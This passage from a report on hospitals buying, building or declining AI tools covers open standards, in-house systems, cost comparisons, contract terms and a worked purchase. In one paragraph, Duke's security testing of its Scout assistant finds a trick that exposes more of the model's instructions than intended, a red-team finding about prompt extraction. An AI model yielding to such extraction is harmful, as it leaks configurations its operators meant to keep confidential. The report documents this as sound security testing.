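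A scribe that runs in the vendor's cloud would probably count as such a service, but software on the hospital's own servers would not. The Act lets vendors keep their trade secrets, which are likely to include a model's weights. It also does not ban penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. In the invented example, the Act would cut any exit fee and might shorten the six weeks of double payment, but it would not change the costs of training and testing.

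### Making a tool easier to replace

Open standards help most with reading data. The main one is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which defines common formats for data such as laboratory results and prescriptions, and a common way for software to request them. Certified American health record systems must offer a FHIR interface for a core set of data. A related standard, SMART on FHIR, lets an outside application open inside the chart with the right patient already selected.

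The core set leaves out much of what nurses chart, and certification covers reading data but not writing it. In the HTI-5 rule, ONC says it intends to "move beyond read-only interactions" and acknowledges that FHIR needs more work for some uses. For now, whether an outside scribe can file its note or queue an order depends largely on what the EHR company supports. ONC also hopes that developers will combine FHIR with newer standards such as the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect language models to outside data and tools.

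Certified systems must be able to export all their patients' electronic health information, and the information-blocking rules bar developers from charging customers who use that function to change systems. The European Health Data Space regulation will require record systems to exchange patient summaries and prescriptions in a common format from March 2029, and images, laboratory results and discharge reports from 2031.

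A hospital can prepare for a change of vendor in several ways without waiting for better standards:

- Keep its own copy of the data that its tools use, with standard codes such as LOINC for laboratory tests, so that staff only have to match each field once.
- Keep its own test materials, including the outcome definition as program code, records from before the first alert, and the recordings and fact lists for testing scribes.
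- Record how many false alarms clinicians will accept for each true case, as well as the threshold itself. The hospital can work out a new threshold from that ratio for any product.
- Store templates and prompts as plain text outside the vendor's system.
- Export the log of scores, alerts and drafts regularly, because a failed vendor may not be there to supply it.

If these steps halved the connection and testing costs in the invented example, the switching cost would fall from $240,000 to $185,000 and the largest yearly premium from $80,000 to about $62,000. Training would then be the largest item, and data standards do not reduce it.

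Some hospitals put an integration platform between the record system and their AI tools, so that each new tool connects to the platform instead of directly to the record. This is common in radiology, where scanners and archives already share a standard image format, DICOM. A platform makes individual tools easier to swap, but the hospital then depends on the platform's vendor, and replacing the platform means reconnecting every tool at once. Platforms make most sense for hospitals that run many outside tools. A hospital that runs two or three may spend more on the platform than it would on switching tools.

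## Buying, building or declining, and what the contract should secure

A hospital that wants to depend less on vendors can build its own tool or go without one, but most hospitals still expect to buy. TechTarget's *Survey* (2026) describes research by the venture capital firm Define Ventures on 62 senior healthcare leaders. Among those at providers, 71% expected to buy AI most or all of the time, down from 78% in 2024. The group is so small that the drop could be due to chance. Several large health systems have recently shown what building involves.

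### What health systems have built

Stanford Health Care's ChatEHR lets clinicians question a language model about a patient's whole record from inside the EHR. It also runs fixed tasks on many patients at once, such as finding those who could move to a less intensive unit. *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs for patient records* (Trang, 2026) reports that three full-time staff took about four months to prototype it and three or four more to pilot it. The same three maintain it, but they belong to an IT department of 900 people. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language models cost about $1,500 a month. If each of the three staff cost a hypothetical $200,000 a year, together they would cost about 33 times as much as the models.

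By July 2026 ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users, according to the Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page. Stanford put the first-year benefit at about $6 million, most of it expected income from freeing beds for new admissions, so a hospital with empty beds would gain far less. A separate estimate of $2.2 million a year in clinicians' time assumes that each query saves ten minutes.

Stanford could also measure the tool's errors, which customers of commercial products often cannot do. Summaries contained an average of 2.33 claims that the record did not support, of which 0.73 were invented and 1.60 contradicted the record. One pilot went poorly at first, with nurses judging only one in eight drafted shift summaries usable.

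Duke Health's Scout also answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scout cut clinicians' time on a task by 37.6% in a randomised crossover trial, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Reviewers found no invented claims among 187, though by the rule of three the true rate of invented claims could be as high as 1.6%.

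Duke then spent January to April 2026 on security and governance reviews. Testers could not extract one patient's data while working in another's record, but they found a trick that exposed more of Scout's instructions than intended. Clinicians testing a discharge summary noticed that the model sometimes misread doses written in prose and added them up wrongly. Duke added instructions to copy medication wording exactly and never calculate a dose, whereas customers of a commercial product would have had to report the fault and wait for a fix.

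Alberta Health Services, the Canadian province's public health system, built an AI scribe. Vaid, Weldon and colleagues (2026), in *Berta*, report that 198 emergency physicians used it for 22,148 sessions in eight months. Running costs, excluding salaries, were under $30 per physician a month, compared with $99 to $600 for commercial scribes. Physicians had to paste each note into the record by hand, and the team had not yet formally evaluated the notes' quality.

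Salaries largely decide whether such a scribe saves money. Suppose a hospital needs two engineers and an analyst, as Alberta did, and they cost $450,000 a year together. If a commercial scribe costs $99 a month per physician, building saves $828 a year on each, so the hospital needs about 540 physicians to break even. At $600 a month it needs 66. The invented hospital pays $300,000 a year for 500 clinicians, or $50 a month each, and at that price it would need 1,875 physicians.

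Some hospitals sell the tools they build. Hughes (2026), in *When does it make sense to build software instead of buy?*, reports that NYU Langone Health and Dana-Farber Cancer Institute are marketing Solavia, which helps oncologists compare a patient's data with current research. A hospital that buys Solavia should test it like any other vendor's product.

Other early builders are moving towards vendors. Boston Children's Hospital and Stanford Medicine Children's Health built internal chatbots and are now adopting OpenAI's healthcare product. Sarah Lindenauer of Boston Children's told Arnett that a partnership would probably make more sense in the long run, given the resources and the pace of change. Ashley Beecy, chief AI officer at Sutter Health in California, expects conversational search to become a standard EHR feature. Epic said in January 2026 that its version was a few months away.

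Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, told Trang that Stanford would not build a tool if Epic's was good enough and cost nothing extra. But he doubts that Epic will build tools for Stanford's own procedures, such as how it decides which surgical patients an internal medicine doctor should help manage. Local tasks like this are the safest to build for, because a vendor is unlikely to offer the same tool for free a year later.

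### What AI coding tools change

AI coding tools can write software from a plain-language description. Michael Hasselberg of Nebraska Medicine said in Becker's Hospital Review's *How Nebraska Medicine is using AI to build instead of buy* that his team now makes prototypes "in days to weeks", whereas a language-processing model used to take six months to a year. The team has released 22 tools, mainly for administrative work such as staffing. He gives much of the credit to language models that other companies have already trained. Moore (2026) argues in *Vibe Coding and Agentic AI are Changing Strategy for Commercial AI Adoption* that clinicians and analysts with some technical knowledge can now make prototypes themselves.

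L.E.K. Consulting (2026) agrees that fast coding is becoming a commodity, but sees lasting advantages in reliability, governance, integration and evidence. Duke's experience fits this view, since Scout's wide release came almost ten months after its first limited launch, and Duke had built prototypes before that. If a project takes 3,000 hours, 1,000 of them programming, an AI coding tool that cuts programming time by 80% saves 800 hours, or 27% of the total. The hospital still has to do the security review, connect the tool to the health record, test it and train staff.

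Each tool a hospital builds also needs maintenance. A speaker quoted by AJMC (2026) warned that a tool with too few uses will not be worth the cost of maintaining it. But a prototype can be valuable even if the hospital never releases it, because it shows staff what they need and gives the hospital an alternative to cite when negotiating price with a vendor.

### Assembling a tool from cloud services

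Most hospitals that build a language-model tool still rent the model. Scout uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and Alberta's pilot used one through the data company Snowflake. Rady Children's Health in California built an assistant on Anthropic's Claude through an existing Amazon contract because, Bruce reports, this made more financial sense than buying one. Banner Health in Arizona also uses Amazon's service for its assistant, according to a customer story that Anthropic published.

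The hospital then controls the prompts, the choice of data and the logs, but not the model's price or how long it remains available. So far prices have fallen. The median cost of a Scout task fell from $1.35 in February 2026 to $0.09 in September, partly because Duke stopped letting users search a patient's entire history at once. A price rise would affect the hospital's costs just as directly, and Duke's busiest week cost $11,926.

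Stanford reduces this dependence by using models from several companies and rerunning its tests when a company changes or retires one. Alberta's code can also use open models running on a hospital's own servers, but the hospital then has to maintain the hardware.

### The three choices side by side

| | Buy | Build or assemble | No new tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to local patients | Unknown until the hospital tests it | Designed around local data, but still needs testing | Staff know the present method and its faults |
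| Cost over several years | Licence, testing, monitoring and switching | Mostly salaries, plus cloud fees | Cases that present care misses |
| Staff | A few, to test and monitor | Engineers, clinicians, security and support for as long as the tool runs | None extra |
| Regulatory duties | Vendor has the developer's duties, hospital the user's | Hospital has both | Unchanged |
| Speed | Fastest if the EHR already includes it | Prototype in weeks or months, wide release often a year or more | Immediate |
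| Control | Whatever the contract secures | High, except over a rented model | Full |

The regulatory row matters most for tools that influence treatment. A hospital that builds such a tool has to decide whether it is a medical device, as a vendor would. That question is easier for Scout because it does not diagnose or recommend treatment.

A large health system can build some tools and buy others. Mount Sinai in New York plans to build a third of its new AI tools, take a third from Epic and buy a third from other vendors, according to *AI Is Everywhere in Healthcare* (Wicklund, 2026). Scott Arnold of Tampa General Hospital is more cautious about building, saying, "We're a healthcare company." A 200-bed hospital with no data team will usually have to choose between buying a tool and going without one.

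### Going without a tool

Staff usually have some way of doing a task already, and an AI tool has to do better than that. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a teaching case in which a hospital installs a sepsis alert to replace the screening nurses did at the start of each shift, using observation and a simpler risk calculator. The fair test is to run the old calculator and the new alert on the same patients.

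A simple published score can perform as well as a commercial tool. In the Yale study of six early-warning systems, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can add up from vital signs, had an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.81 for Epic's Deterioration Index. The best commercial tool reached 0.90, so a purchase can still be worthwhile, but a buyer who had not compared the products with a score like NEWS would have thought them all useful.

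A hospital that declines a tool may miss out on a benefit, since an alert like MetroHealth's can speed up treatment. It should write down why it declined and what would make it reconsider, such as a lower price or a new feature in its EHR.

### Model clauses and guides

The family physician Chauhan warns that a buyer loses its commercial leverage once it has signed, so the terms below belong in the first draft of the contract. The fullest published set of terms is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document for public buyers. It has a lighter version for less risky systems. According to the law firm Cooley, buyers attach the clauses to an ordinary purchase contract. A summary by the privacy association IAPP lists clauses on rights over data, corrective action, indemnity and audits.

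Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticises the 2025 update as minor and its commentary as little help in applying the clauses. The clauses also require "appropriate" accuracy, so the hospital has to supply the numbers. Still, a hospital can use them to obtain much of the AI Act's protection before the Act's duties for medical devices begin. Private and American hospitals can use them too.

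### Testing, disclosure and changes

*A silent run before payment* protects the hospital from paying for a tool it then decides not to use. Vendors resist because they have to install the software before they are paid, and the hospital may take its time. A fixed end date, pass marks agreed in advance and a set-up fee that counts towards the licence would meet most of these objections.

Some buyers want to pay vendors by results, but the choice of result matters. In a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denied requests. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, rising to 84% after human review. This does not prove that the payment terms caused the errors, but a hospital should tie payment to accuracy or patients' outcomes, not to savings.

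*Disclosure of training data and test results* has to be a contract term because federal rules stop requiring it on 28 December 2026. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 source attributes into the contract and requiring them again at every model update. The hospital should add items the list left out, such as the definition of the label. Vendors often answer that the design is proprietary. Chauhan advises withdrawing if this prevents the buyer from examining the validation data.

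A *performance floor* obliges the vendor to repair the tool or release the hospital from the contract if accuracy on local patients falls below a stated level. Many vendors prefer to promise only that the software will work as documented, which guarantees little if the documentation contains no numbers. Thompson Coburn's *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations* (2026) describes warranties as legally binding assurances about how the system behaves. A simple way to put numbers into a warranty is to attach the vendor's own test results to the contract.

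Vendors can fairly object that measured sensitivity might fall below the floor by chance. For the invented hospital's sepsis alert, which has a sensitivity of 60%, the floor could be 50%, measured on at least 350 sepsis cases. Chance alone would almost never breach that floor, while a real fall to 45% would breach it about 97% of the time. Because successful alerts prevent some of the cases they predict, the hospital and vendor should measure sensitivity during the silent run, and afterwards only on patients whose alerts the hospital has hidden at random.

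*Notice of model changes* should cover the prompts and safety filters as well as the model. Chauhan also asks for evidence that accuracy has not fallen and for the right to stay on a fixed version while the buyer checks the new one. Vendors resist because supporting several versions is expensive, and a scribe company may have no choice but to switch when its supplier retires a model. The notice period should be as long as the buyer's test. The invented hospital's silent run takes about three months, so 30 days' notice would not be enough. Urgent security fixes can be an exception.

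*The right to audit and publish results* would have let the veterans' scribe study name the products it compared. Vendors fear unfair tests and the loss of trade secrets. The contract can give them 30 days to correct mistakes and remove confidential details before publication, but no veto.

### Patient data and logs

*Limits on the vendor's use of patient data* need careful wording because American privacy law does not cover properly de-identified health records, so a ban that mentions only identifiable records leaves a large gap. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, advises hospitals to consider also restricting the use of de-identified data, prompts, outputs and usage records for training, fine-tuning or benchmarking. It also recommends retention schedules and deletion or return of the data. Deleting records does not remove what a model has already learned from them, so the limits have to apply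 from the first day.

Vendors resist limits on their use of hospital data because they need it to improve their products. Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care* advises AI companies to secure clear training rights or risk losing access to the data they need to grow. Patients may benefit too, since an AI scribe needs recordings of the local accent to learn it. A hospital could let the vendor use its data to tune the hospital's own copy, and allow wider use only with separate permission and a lower fee.

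The same limits should apply to every company the vendor relies on. Data from a consultation may pass through a transcription service, a language-model company and an analytics firm, and Chauhan recommends a list that names each company and the data it receives.

*Access to logs* matters most after something goes wrong. Alaap Shah, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, says developers often hold the logs and performance data a hospital would need to explain a failure. Chauhan's test is whether the vendor can reproduce the exact prompt, output, model version and clinical context for one patient three years later. Vendors may object to the cost of storage or to revealing their prompts. Regularly copying the logs to the hospital's own servers would settle the objection about storage, and a confidentiality term would settle the one about prompts.

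### Liability and exit

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims. Mello and Guha (2024) expect injured patients to struggle with claims over AI until the law adapts. Their paper, *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, recommends that hospitals negotiate licences carefully to reduce their risk. Morgan Lewis suggests dividing responsibility by cause. For example, the vendor could answer for defects in the model's design, and the hospital for using the model on patients its instructions exclude.

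Clearwater, a healthcare security firm, lists limits on liability, indemnity, insurance and intellectual property among the points on which vendors push back most. A common compromise is to cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees. With that cap on the $300,000 scribe, the hospital would have to pay $1.7 million of a $2 million settlement caused entirely by the software. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* describes higher caps for clinical decision support than for administrative tools, and advises that the vendor's insurance policies name the hospital as an additional insured. If the vendor is small, that insurance may be worth more than the indemnity, because the company may be unable to pay.

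*Data export and help on exit* make it easier to switch vendors. The contract can require the vendor to hand over scores, alerts, drafts and local settings in a usable format, and to keep the tool running at the same price for a set period, such as 90 days. Epstein Becker Green's *Essential Checklist* adds terms on returning or destroying data afterwards. Vendors tend to be most reluctant to hand over local versions of their models, which contain their own work. A hospital can usually do without these if it keeps the data it needs to retrain another product.

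A small hospital will not get all of these terms from a large EHR company. It should insist on access to logs and limits on data use, because it cannot make up for their absence later. A one-year contract that it can leave at no charge can substitute for a guaranteed minimum level of performance.

### A worked purchase

A hypothetical 200-bed hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year, and 1,500 of them have an unplanned readmission within 30 days. A nurse has time to phone 2,000 patients a year after they go home. A vendor offers a readmission score for $60,000 a year and says the 2,000 patients with the highest scores will include 675 (45%) of the 1,500 who return.

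The free alternative is LACE, a published index that adds points for length of stay, emergency admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits. Monitoring the vendor's score would cost another $20,000 a year in staff time. The hospital's trial of the phone calls suggests they prevent one readmission in ten, and the finance office values each prevented readmission at $8,000. Every extra patient the score finds is therefore worth $800, so the score has to find 100 more a year than LACE to cover its $80,000 cost.

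| Step | What the hospital finds | What would stop the sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | The nurse has time to call, and the calls work | Nobody can act on the score, or the calls prevent nothing |
| 2. Free alternative | LACE finds 495 of the 1,500 | LACE finds more than 575, so that even the vendor's claim adds fewer than 100 |
| 3. Disclosure | The vendor defines readmission as the hospital does | The vendor will not define it, or the score needs billing codes that arrive after discharge |
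| 4. Draft contract | The vendor accepts a free silent run and the data limits, but keeps its liability cap | The vendor refuses the run or insists on training on patients' records |
| 5. Past year's records | The score finds 600, or 105 more than LACE | Fewer than 100 more, or much worse results than LACE for one group of patients |
| 6. Three-month silent run | The score finds 143 of 375 and LACE 124 | Scores arrive after patients have left, or find no more than LACE |
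| 7. Price | The vendor cuts the licence to $40,000 | The vendor keeps it at $60,000 |

The quickest checks come first, so the hospital can reject a poor product before it spends time on data. At step 2 the vendor's claim looks good, because 675 is 180 more than LACE finds. When the product is tested on past records, that advantage falls to 105. In the silent run it finds 19 more than LACE in three months, or 76 a year, but with so few cases the gap between 76 and 105 could be chance.

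The two tests together give 124 extra patients in 15 months, or 99 a year, one short of the 100 needed at $60,000. At that price the score would only cover its cost, so the hospital would gain nothing by taking on a new system. At $40,000 the score needs to find 75 extra patients a year, so the hospital signs for one year. The contract lets it leave without a fee if the score finds fewer than 50 more patients than LACE. That threshold is below 75 because the calls will prevent some of the readmissions the score predicts.
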